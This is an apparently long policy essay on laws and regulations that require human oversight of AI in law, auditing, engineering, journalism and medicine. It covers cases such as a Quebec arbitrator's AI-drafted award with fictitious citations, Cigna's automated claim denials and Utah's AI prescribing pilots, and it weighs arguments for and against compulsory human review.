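In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Superior Court of Quebec set aside an arbitrator's award after concluding, on the balance of probabilities, that he had delegated his authority to AI and given up his role of reviewing the result. A care home had claimed about C$1.2 million in back payments from a public health body, and the arbitrator had dismissed the claim as too late. The court found that every legal authority he had relied on in his own reasoning was fictitious. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. This seems to be the first time a state court has annulled an award written by AI, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

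The arbitrator's answer may well have been defensible. The care home also argued that the law did not allow such a short deadline, but the court rejected this because genuine appeal rulings had upheld similar clauses. So a duty to be accurate would not fully explain the court's decision. The parties had chosen this arbitrator and were entitled to his decision.

Another of the court's reasons was that people who try to justify a first impression in writing often discover that it was wrong. An arbitrator who lets AI write the reasons misses that check, and can end up with a fluent defence of a conclusion he has barely considered. The same could happen to a lawyer who asks AI for a draft before thinking about the case.

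The court still allows arbitrators to use research assistants, clerks and help with translation or citations, as long as they remain responsible for the drafting. It also accepted that an award might stand if AI use was minimal or concerned a minor point.

But the ruling will be hard to apply to better software. The court inferred delegation from the fake authorities. An arbitrator who handed the whole decision to a more reliable model, and received real citations, would have delegated just as much without leaving that evidence. As models invent fewer cases, courts will lose their easiest evidence of delegation, and arbitrators will be more tempted to delegate. Drafts and chat logs could replace that evidence, but arbitrators' deliberations are confidential, so a losing party may struggle to get them.

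### What counts as delegating

SB 574 does not define "delegate" or "the practice of law". In *California SB 574*, a commentary written before the bill passed, Fraser (2026) objects that California's courts have struggled for a century with what "the practice of law" means. Paralegals write first drafts and software handles client intake, and few people think the lawyer has done anything wrong. Yet a court has treated customised software suggestions about legal forms as the practice of law. Fraser also points out that a ban works differently from a duty to supervise. If drafting advice counts as the practice of law, having AI do it would be unlawful however carefully a lawyer reviewed the result.

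Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* is more relaxed about the ban and predicts that it will do little to deter lawyers from using AI as a tool. The wording supports this view, because the section containing the ban also sets conditions for lawyers who use AI "to assist in the practice of law", which would make no sense if all such help were illegal. The Ninth Circuit's order also offers a possible test. Older California case law allows unlicensed people to do preparatory work if the lawyer merges it into her own final product. The court doubted that Sethi and Rounds could have done this without reading the cases their writers cited.

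A lawyer who edits an AI-drafted motion has probably merged the draft into her own work if she knows the file, reads the authorities and decides that the argument is the right one to make. The number of changes is weak evidence either way, since a good draft may need few and a lawyer can rewrite many sentences without questioning the strategy. A disciplinary panel would learn more by asking her to explain why the motion makes this argument and not another. An arbitrator who edits an AI draft of an award is at much greater risk, because SB 574 protects every part of the decision process and the Quebec court treated writing the reasons as part of deciding.

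Suppose AI drafts 200 routine letters demanding payment and the lawyer reads ten. If she wrote the template and the software only fills in names, dates and sums, its work is close to clerical. If the software reads each file and decides what the client can claim, 190 clients have received legal work that no lawyer has seen. Reading a sample might still count as "reasonable steps" to verify the output, but it would do little to answer a charge that she delegated legal work to the software. If the letters were court filings, she would have to verify every citation in all 200.

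English guidance is more open to sampling. The SRA accepts that a supervisor may need to see only a small sample of work that is broadly low-risk and standardised, as long as it includes work the junior did not ask her to look at. But if ten of the 200 letters are wrong, a random sample of ten has a 59% chance of containing none of them. AI can also repeat one mistake in every letter of a certain type, such as those about disputed debts, and a random sample may miss a rare type. The lawyer would do better to read all the unusual letters and sample the rest.

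### Garfield, a law firm built on AI

Garfield, a firm that recovers unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in England and Wales, uses AI for much more of its work than either lawyer. The user uploads an unpaid invoice, and the system advises whether there is a claim, writes the letters, issues proceedings and prepares the documents for trial. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that the firm charged £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter before legal action.

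The SRA authorised the firm in spring 2025, after a process that lasted eight months. It sought assurances about quality checks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and set out several safeguards:

- The system cannot propose case law, where the regulator thought the risk of invention was high.
- It takes a step only if the client has approved it.
- Named solicitors answer for all its output and for anything that goes wrong.
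- The firm carries insurance and supervised claims more closely after its launch.

The ban on proposing case law is probably the most effective of these, because it removes a whole class of error instead of relying on somebody to spot it. The client's approval is a weaker safeguard, because a plumber can confirm that a customer owes him £2,000 but can't tell whether the letter follows the right court procedure. The firm has to check that. Philip Young, its co-founder, told Legal Futures that he was watching all the documents at launch and would move to risk-based sampling once he was confident in them. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* names Young as head of legal practice, so the regulator knows whom to hold responsible.

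Garfield won its first trial on May 14, 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*, a freelancer paid about £400 in fees, recovered £7,000 and defeated a counterclaim. Garfield's system did the work before the trial, and a human barrister argued the case. The firm has handled more than 600 claims and recovered around £500,000, according to Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026). These totals are poor evidence of how often the system makes mistakes, but they show what clients could lose under a strict non-delegation rule. Few lawyers would do all that work for £400, and many of Garfield's clients would otherwise have written off the debt.

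Other firms have followed. In February 2026, the SRA authorised LawFairy, which handles immigration questions entirely through AI. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, says no other country currently mirrors the regulator's approach. LawFairy has completed its first consumer case, for a Swiss national who needed a UK visa (Rose, 2026, *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*). Conclusive Legal, which offers fixed-price litigation and calls itself "human first", opened on November 24 (Legal Futures, 2026, *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval*).

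English law on delegation has also loosened. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal held in *Mazur* that people without authorisation may carry out litigation tasks for an authorised lawyer who keeps responsibility and control. The SRA had previously accepted only that unauthorised people could support such a lawyer, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. The ruling concerned people, but an AI-based firm could reasonably argue that it extends by analogy to software. The firm would still have to show real control. RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) notes that under the new guidance, supervision structures that exist only on paper are not enough.

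A California lawyer who copied Garfield's model would take a serious risk after January 1. Advising people whether they have a claim is hard to describe as clerical, and once she began checking only a sample of the advice, she would not see most of it. In England, she could defend herself by showing that she controlled the system and answered for its errors. Under SB 574 that might not be enough, because the law restricts who may do the work as well as who answers for it.

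### Accountants, engineers and journalists

Italy applies a non-delegation rule to all the "intellectual professions", which include lawyers, accountants, architects and engineers. Under Article 13 of Law 132 of 2025, in force since October 10, 2025, these professionals may use AI only for instrumental and supporting activities, and their own intellectual work must prevail. They must also tell clients which AI systems they use, in clear, simple and exhaustive language. SB 574 requires such disclosure only to the court.

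"Prevail" is about as vague as "delegate". If AI writes a contract in one minute and a lawyer spends 20 minutes reviewing it, her work prevails when measured by time spent, but not by words written. The sensible reading is that she must make the important decisions, but this isn't explicit in the article.

The binding International Standard on Auditing 220 makes the engagement partner, who leads the audit, responsible for its overall quality. Its explanatory material lists automation bias among the things that can impair an auditor's judgement. In June 2025, Britain's Financial Reporting Council added guidance on AI that explains how firms might document their tools but imposes no new requirements. The council's review of the six largest firms found that they did not formally monitor how such tools affected audit quality. The partner may therefore be responsible for an audit that used a tool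 whose effect on quality the firm has not measured.

American engineers have perhaps the most demanding rule. Only a licensed engineer in "responsible charge" of a design, meaning direct control and personal supervision, may put a professional seal on it. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that reviewing finished drawings is not enough if the engineer had no part in developing them. In a case where an engineer sealed AI-assisted design documents after only a cursory review, its ethics board found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of AI itself. A lawyer can probably adopt an AI draft by studying it closely afterwards, but that may not be enough for an engineer who first sees a design when it is complete.

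Journalists in most democracies need no licence, so their protection comes mainly from contracts. Politico's agreement with its union required 60 days' notice of AI that would substantially affect members' work, and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that two of Politico's AI products had broken the agreement, one that published live summaries of political events and one that generated policy reports for paying subscribers. A New York bill, the FAIR News Act, would require news written largely by AI to be labelled and reviewed by a person before publication.

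| Standard | Is it binding? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's Article 13 | Yes, but it sets no penalty of its own | Professional disciplinary bodies, and courts if a client sues |
| International auditing standard | Yes, where national rules adopt it | Audit regulators |
| British guidance on AI in audits | No | Nobody directly |
| Responsible charge | Yes, under state licensing laws | State engineering boards |
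| Engineers' ethics opinions | No | Nobody directly, though licensing boards may consider them |
| Politico's union contract | Yes, on Politico | The union, through arbitration |
| New York FAIR News Act | Only if enacted | Depends on the final text |

Clinicians have comparable duties under their own licensing laws. Journalists are the exception, because their union can enforce its contract only while it lasts and may trade away the AI clause in the next round of bargaining. A reader misled by an AI summary is not a party to the contract and has no licensing board to complain to.

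## Medicine: review by clinicians and tasks reserved to licensed people

Insurers can use software to refuse payment for care, clinicians can take advice from it, and in a few pilots it treats patients itself. American lawmakers have tightened the rules on automated refusals, while Utah has relaxed its rules on treatment by software. This makes some sense, because a human check on treatment can delay care that somebody needs, while one on refusals mostly slows down refusals.

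### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica described how the insurer Cigna denied claims with a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). The software checked each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. Claims that didn't match went to a Cigna doctor for denial. Internal documents showed that these doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

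One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, is a physician and appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor had looked at the records and still got it wrong, so reviewing a patient's records does not guarantee a sensible decision. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

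Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. In July 2023, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay clinicians faster for a few relatively cheap procedures. In a longer reply, the company said PxDx covers about 50 procedures and stressed that the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. It also said that 94% of the claims are paid automatically, that the software does not use AI or algorithms, and that doctors review the claims whose codes don't match.

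Much of this is compatible with ProPublica's figures. A system that handled five million claims and paid 94% of them would still refuse 300,000. The main dispute is over what counts as "review". Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

A court may eventually settle the dispute over Cigna's use of algorithms to deny health claims. In 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a proposed class action proceed because Cigna's own rules called for a human doctor to evaluate medical need, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In August 2026 the parties proposed a timetable in which arguments over whether to certify the class would run until March 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines*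 (2026).

### Individual review or a signature?

California already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, but a doctor who clicked through cases in batches of 50 could claim to comply. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, makes that claim much harder to sustain. Under the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician must make the decision by considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. The law sets no minimum review time, but a clinician cannot consider all of these in 1.2 seconds.

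SB 1120 covers any "algorithm, or other software tool" as well as AI, so Cigna's point that PxDx isn't AI would not help the company. Because the law expressly covers reviews after treatment, an insurer would also seem to have a weak argument that it doesn't "deny" care by refusing to pay for a test the patient has already had.

Federal law creates the larger gap because it largely shields self-funded health plans from state insurance rules. Many big employers have such plans, in which they pay their staff's medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. These plans cover more than half of the Americans who have insurance through work.

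Medicare Advantage plans are the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Since January 2024, federal rules have required them to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the plan issues it. In February 2024 the Medicare agency explained that plans may use algorithms to assist with these decisions, but would break the rules if they used an algorithm that decides from a larger data set instead of the patient's own circumstances. The agency proposed further safeguards on AI later that year but left them out of its final rule in April 2025.

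At least four more states passed laws on insurers' use of software in 2025.

| Law | Limit on software | Does it require individual review? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | May not deny, delay or modify care | Yes, of the history, circumstances and provider's recommendation |
| Medicare Advantage rules | May assist, but the decision must rest on the patient's own circumstances | Yes, by a professional with relevant expertise |
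| Arizona HB 2175 | May not be the only thing the medical director relies on | Yes, with independent medical judgement |
| Maryland HB 820 | May not deny, delay or modify care | Probably, in combination with older state law |
| Nebraska LB 77 | May not be the sole basis for a denial | Not in the clause on AI |
| Texas SB 815 | May not make a denial, wholly or partly | The ban leaves the decision to people but does not describe their review |

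Nebraska's wording is the weakest and has the same problem as the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, since an insurer can point to a doctor's signature as a second basis for its decision. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the output of matching software would find it difficult to meet an existing duty to be objective and flexible in each case.

Individual review is expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that handling a denial in the usual way can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. Insurers bound by the new laws may go back to paying them, which would help patients but raise premiums somewhat. Alan Muney, who helped develop Cigna's PxDx system, was certain it had saved billions. There is also evidence of harm from automated review. The insurance broker NFP cites a US Senate committee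 report that linked AI-based claims software to a surge in denials of care after hospital stays.

In January 2026 the federal government began a trial in six states that uses AI companies to screen certain procedures in traditional Medicare, where advance approval had been rare. A licensed clinician must make any final decision to refuse coverage, but the companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare. A clinician working for one of them can therefore meet the review requirement and still be under pressure to refuse.

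### Who answers for advice

Most medical AI only advises. It might suggest a dose or flag a shadow on a scan, and a clinician decides what to do. Professional bodies agree that clinicians must use their own judgement, but differ over who should be held responsible for bad advice.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American doctors, puts the responsibility on the doctor. Its advisory 2024 guidance treats a failure to apply human judgement to AI output as a breach of professional duty. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a reason beyond the recommendation itself.

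Ahpra, the Australian agency that regulates health practitioners, takes nearly the same view. Practitioners remain responsible for safe care whatever tools they use, and they must still oversee a tool that has official approval. Even when AI only writes up a consultation, the doctor must check the notes.

The American Medical Association (AMA), a voluntary association of doctors, would spread the liability more widely. Its policy is that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and carry insurance for them. If a hospital forces doctors to use a system in a way that prevents them from reducing the risk, the AMA wants the hospital to be liable. The AMA has an obvious interest in moving liability away from doctors, but it is reasonable to hold each party responsible for what it controls.

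Suppose a hospital requires its doctors to use a dosing program that hides the data behind each dose, and a doctor approves an overdose. The Federation of State Medical Boards would question the doctor for accepting a dose she couldn't check, while the AMA would question the hospital for giving her no way to check it. These positions are compatible because a licensing board decides whether she may keep practising and a court decides who pays damages. California's AB 2575, which was vetoed, would have moved liability towards the hospital.

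Clinicians may also eventually have to justify refusing to use AI. In a large Swedish mammography trial, for example, radiologists detected more cancers with AI than without it.

### Illinois reserves therapy for people

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it.

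Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and general messages. It may also help them keep notes, follow a client's progress in anonymised data and find outside resources. If the software records or transcribes sessions, the client must consent in writing. AI may draft a treatment plan, but a licensed professional must review and approve it. The act bans some uses even if a therapist watches live and can interrupt. AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions.

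The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada, which restricted AI in mental health care the same summer, allows fines of up to $15,000. Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont passed similar laws later.

The line between therapy and conversation is hard to draw. The Illinois act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A general-purpose chatbot that never advertises therapy may well fall outside the act, even if a user tells it about her depression every night. The law most restricts companies that openly offer treatment. The maker of Ash, an AI therapy app, responded by blocking users in Illinois, and some of them probably turned to chatbots not designed for therapy.

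The act also bans a use that has some evidence in its favour. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used a therapy chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or were put on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by about half in those who used the chatbot, far more than in those who waited. But staff monitored the messages and could step in, so the trial tested supervised software. It is also easy for a treatment to do better than a waiting list. The trial is decent evidence for allowing more supervised trials, but it only weakly supports letting a chatbot practise alone.

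### Utah's renewals pilot

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of state rules so that a company can test a product for a limited time. The industry's regulator must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In health care, two agencies can therefore temporarily let software do a task reserved to licensed people without a new vote in the legislature.

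A pilot launched in January 2026 uses AI from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. It covered 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure and depression, and excluded controlled substances. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The system checks a national database for a newer prescription, asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in her health, and then either approves the renewal or refers her to a doctor.

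The signed contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), reduces human review in three phases. Doctors check every prescription renewal before it reaches a pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The contract lists metrics, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set the agreement rate required to move to the next phase.

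Utah agreed not to discipline a provider whose only part in a Doctronic prescription renewal is to be its named prescriber. The doctor would not answer to the licensing authority for a decision made in her name but not by her, whereas a lawyer who signs a brief answers for every citation in it. Injured patients can still sue Doctronic, but the company's terms of service claimed that it could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed striking out the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals.

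The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. The letter, signed by 11 of the board's 14 members, urged the state to suspend the pilot at once. The state refused the next day. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. This is a fair defence of the first phase, but it does not apply to the second.

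The most serious medical objection is that the database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not that her kidneys are failing or that a hospital doctor told her to stop a medicine last week. The AI office conceded in its memorandum that such gaps matter most in chronic illness, which the pilot treats, but replied that ordinary care often has the same gaps. Covering doctors approve renewals from long queues, and pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. The office proposed to encourage, but not require, access to patients' full records. It also recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring regular physician visits for people on blood thinners.

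Early results are mixed. The AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. When the AI did not recommend renewal, doctors thought it too cautious 31% of the time. At these rates, doctors would dispute about 65 recommended renewals per 1,000 requests. If they later reviewed only 5–10% of renewals, they would see about three to seven of those 65.

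Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors over renewals as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months into the pilot, recorded no serious safety incidents. The office said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. The state has not rushed to drop human review, as Origo reported in October that doctors still had to approve every renewal.

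### The acne pilot, stage by stage

On October 5, 2026, Utah went further and let an app from Nolla Health start new treatment. An adult with mild to moderate acne scans her face and answers questions about her health. The AI scores the acne and picks from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The pilot excludes pregnant patients and those with weakened immune systems, and Nolla must report any harm to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

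| Patients | When a doctor checks | Evidence that would justify the next step |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Before the prescription goes out | Doctors who haven't seen the AI's choice make a similar one, and none of the differences is dangerous |
| Next 400 | After the prescription has gone out | Few side effects, and almost no prescriptions that a doctor would have stopped |
| From the 501st | A sample only | Results at least as good as in ordinary care, before adding other drugs or younger patients |

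HealthDay reports that doctors review the second group's prescriptions weekly and then sample at least 10% once a month, but *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, from the local radio station 890 KDXU, reports daily reviews followed by weekly samples. A review delayed by a few days makes little difference to a patient with dry skin, but it could matter to someone who didn't realise she was pregnant and received a retinoid, a type of acne drug that doctors advise against in pregnancy.

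Results from 100 patients can reveal a badly flawed system but not a rare danger. If none of them is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without harm, that upper limit falls to 0.6%, which is probably acceptable for redness and peeling but far too high for serious bleeding. Utah should therefore have results from many more patients before it relaxes review of blood thinners. Even the 1,250 patients in the first two renewal phases would lower the limit only to 0.24%, if none were harmed.

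Agreement between doctors and the AI is also weaker evidence than it looks. Nolla reports that doctors agreed with its system in over 96% of internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. Automation bias could explain some of that agreement if the doctors saw the AI's answer first. A better test would hide the answer from them and have someone outside the company judge any disagreements. Utah's arrangement includes some outside oversight. Nolla met the licensing board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, HealthDay reports.

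Utah approved two more clinical pilots at the same time. August AI's system will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness's system will plan exercises for pelvic floor disorders, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human review. Requiring approval is a better safeguard than a patient count alone, provided the regulators are willing to refuse it.

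### Federal law on AI prescribing

Utah can waive its own laws but not federal law, which requires a prescription drug to be prescribed by a practitioner licensed to give it. Software has no licence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewals pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilots therefore depend partly on the FDA's restraint, and the agency could change its position. Lawyers also disagree about whether such systems need FDA authorisation as medical devices, as ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor* reports.

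The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI count as a prescribing practitioner if a state's law authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the product. The bill does not require a doctor to review each prescription, but the FDA condition would make it stricter than Utah in one way. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes before then.

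### Protection or restricted access

Supporters of reserved tasks argue that patients can't judge medical work. A licence shows that a practitioner has been trained, and the state can revoke it if she is careless. ICT&health reports that researchers at Harvard Law School and commentators in the *New England Journal of Medicine* have argued that even a routine prescription renewal is a clinical decision, because the patient's health may have changed. A doctor can also notice things a questionnaire doesn't cover, such as a suspicious mole beside a patient's acne. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, thinks autonomous medical AI should have to meet very high standards and doubts that it can.

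The case against these requirements starts with the difficulty many people have getting care from a licensed clinician. The AI office's memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. KDXU reports that, according to Nolla, the average wait for a dermatologist there is 61 days and 11 counties have none. A visit costs $150 to $300, compared with about $5 a month for the app and perhaps $50 for the medicine. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies another renewals pilot by citing shortages that leave up to 500,000 residents without adequate mental health care. Illinois reserves therapy for licensed people, but this does not increase the number of them.

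Some of the claims about access are overstated. The memorandum cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines properly. People skip medicines because of cost, side effects and forgetfulness as well as expired prescriptions, so easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. The company's figures on waiting times also do not show that its app treats acne well.

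The case for reserving a task to licensed people is strongest where a mistake can do serious harm before anyone notices, as with a suicidal patient or someone on blood thinners. It is weak for acne creams, some of which patients can already buy without a prescription. Illinois doesn't make this distinction, and a therapy program can't earn an exception under its act, however well tested it is. Utah has a way for programs to earn an exception but hasn't published the pass mark for renewals. States have changed who may perform reserved tasks before without abandoning licences. Utah, for example, has extended prescribing powers to nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants, all of whom can lose a licence if they prescribe badly.

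## Reasons for making human oversight compulsory, and the objections

The American Medical Association and Utah's AI office disagree about whether a doctor's check on software is worth the delay. Similar disputes arise in every field with an oversight rule, partly because people want the rules for different reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles a person might have, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting dignity and taking responsibility. A rule that suits one role may not suit another. For example, a clerk who signs everything gives an injured person somebody to blame but won't catch many mistakes.

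Most of the case for compulsory oversight comes down to four arguments, about accountability, errors, dignity and professional competence.

### Accountability

1. Somebody should answer for any decision that can seriously harm a person.
2. Software cannot answer for a decision.
3. A person who approves the software's output can fairly answer for it.
4. So the law should require a person to approve such decisions.

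Few people dispute the first premise. On a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture described having someone accountable as central to "the social covenant we have with each other". The second premise reflects how courts work. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021) points out that many forms of liability are much easier to prove if a defendant whom the law recognises did something harmful. Liability is harder to prove when an employer buys software from outside. In *Regulating AI at Work*, Adams-Prassl gives the example of companies that search criminal records automatically to screen job applicants and sometimes report on the wrong person. The employer can blame the screening company, and the screening company can blame its data.

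The third premise is the weakest, because a person can approve an output without controlling it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the indirect reading was wrong. Managers had also kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. In another case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misidentified her, and the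 car's own emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief soon suggested Uber was probably not at fault, while the safety driver, who had been looking down, faced a possible manslaughter charge.

Operators don't always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer. Elish notes that its operators had no way to see the fault, and that the story came out only after months of inquiry. Crumple zones are more likely when news breaks quickly and somebody was in a position to intervene, and a law that requires a reviewer puts somebody in that position by design.

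Lawmakers can answer this objection by giving the reviewer real authority and making the company liable too. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives reviewers some of that authority by barring platforms from punishing staff who override the software. California's vetoed AB 2575 tried to make companies liable as well. *Humans Outside the Loop* would go further and move liability from the people who supervise an AI system to those outside the loop.

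This is a good answer, but it weakens the case for compulsory review. If the company must pay for every wrongful dismissal, it is already accountable for the decision, whether or not a supervisor approved it. A reviewer can still add some accountability, because she can explain why she agreed and, if she is a professional, could lose her licence. The accountability argument therefore supports the duties of lawyers and doctors better than having a supervisor confirm a score.

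### Error correction

1. The system makes some harmful errors.
2. A reviewer will catch some of them.
3. Catching them prevents more harm than the reviewer causes through her own mistakes and delays.
4. So requiring review reduces harm.

The third premise often goes unstated, although the argument fails without it. Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct results. If all mistakes are equally bad, review helps only when it corrects more mistakes than it introduces, which means *c* × *e* must be greater than *f* × (1 − *e*).

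Suppose 50 out of 1,000 automated decisions are wrong, and a reviewer corrects 30 of them. If she also overturns 4% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 38 mistakes, and the total rises from 50 to 58. She reduces the total only if she overturns less than about 3.2% of the correct decisions. If the software improves until only ten decisions are wrong, and she still catches 60% of errors, that limit falls to 0.6%. A reviewer who used to reduce mistakes can therefore start adding to them as the software improves, even if she does her job as well as before.

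Some mistakes are worse than others. A wrongful dismissal costs somebody an income, while wrongly cancelling a justified one leaves the employer with a poor worker for a while. If the first is five times as harmful as the second, the reviewer in the original example could overturn almost 16% of the correct dismissals and still do more good than harm. This helps to justify laws such as SB 947, which require a check before a dismissal but not before a decision to keep somebody on.

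Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, raise a basic problem with the second premise, using policing as their main case. They distinguish narrow AI, built for one task, from general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A narrow tool might give an officer a risk score with a known error rate. The officer only has to decide whether the score makes sense given other facts, without redoing the calculation. A general-purpose model can write the whole analysis. To find a mistake in it, the officer must already know the right analysis or work it out, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

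The argument is strong for summaries. If a model leaves a threat out of its summary of an incident report, a supervisor deciding whether a child needs protection can discover the omission only by reading the report. The argument is weaker where the work contains claims that somebody can check separately. A lawyer can look up the cases cited in a brief much faster than she could write it.

Relins and Birks also doubt that experts can assess such models in advance, because there is no agreement on what counts as a good answer or how to measure it. They recommend that police forces prefer narrow tools where these would work, and pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have suitable tests for particular tasks. A force could start gathering evidence by having analysts redo a random 5% of summaries without seeing the model's version. It would still save most of the time and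 learn roughly how often the model omits important facts, though the analysts might disagree about which facts are important.

### Dignity and the right to a hearing

1. Somebody who faces a serious decision is owed reasons and a hearing.
2. A hearing is worth little unless the listener can understand the case and change the outcome.
3. Only a person can be that listener.
4. So a person with authority must hear anybody who faces a serious decision.

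An essay on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, applies this argument to courts and government agencies. They owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can feel what a prison term or the loss of benefits would mean. The essay cites the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Morgan v. United States* for the principle that whoever hears a case must also decide it. Under that principle, an official could not just collect facts and leave software to weigh them. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be counted. An attendance log might record that a worker was late nine times, but not that the bus company had cancelled her route.

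The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects the general claim that people have a right to a human decision. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he finds several possible justifications for such a right inadequate and argues for a right to better decisions, whether from people or machines. A benefits applicant might reasonably prefer a fair automated decision today, with clear reasons and a way to appeal, to one from an official who has only four minutes for each file.

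If a person decides the appeal, though, human review has only moved to a later stage. Huq is wary of individual appeals too. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of parents, mostly wealthy, who object to their children's low but correct grades. If officials give way, more grades end up wrong. Huq would have reviewers focus on how well the tool performs overall.

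That argument is persuasive for grades and loans, where most of the relevant facts are on record. It is less persuasive for a worker accused of fraud because the software confused her with somebody else. It doesn't help her that the software is right 99% of the time, and she may be the only person who can explain what happened.

The dignity argument therefore supports a conversation before the decision or a proper review afterwards. It gives little support to SB 947's corroboration rule, which a manager can satisfy without speaking to the employee. It better supports Adams-Prassl's proposals, under which a worker could get written reasons, discuss the facts with a competent person with authority, and have a wrong decision corrected. Adams-Prassl would also require meaningful human involvement in every dismissal.

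### Competence and trust

1. Clients and patients often cannot judge the quality of professional work.
2. A licence shows that a practitioner has met a standard, and a regulator can take it away.
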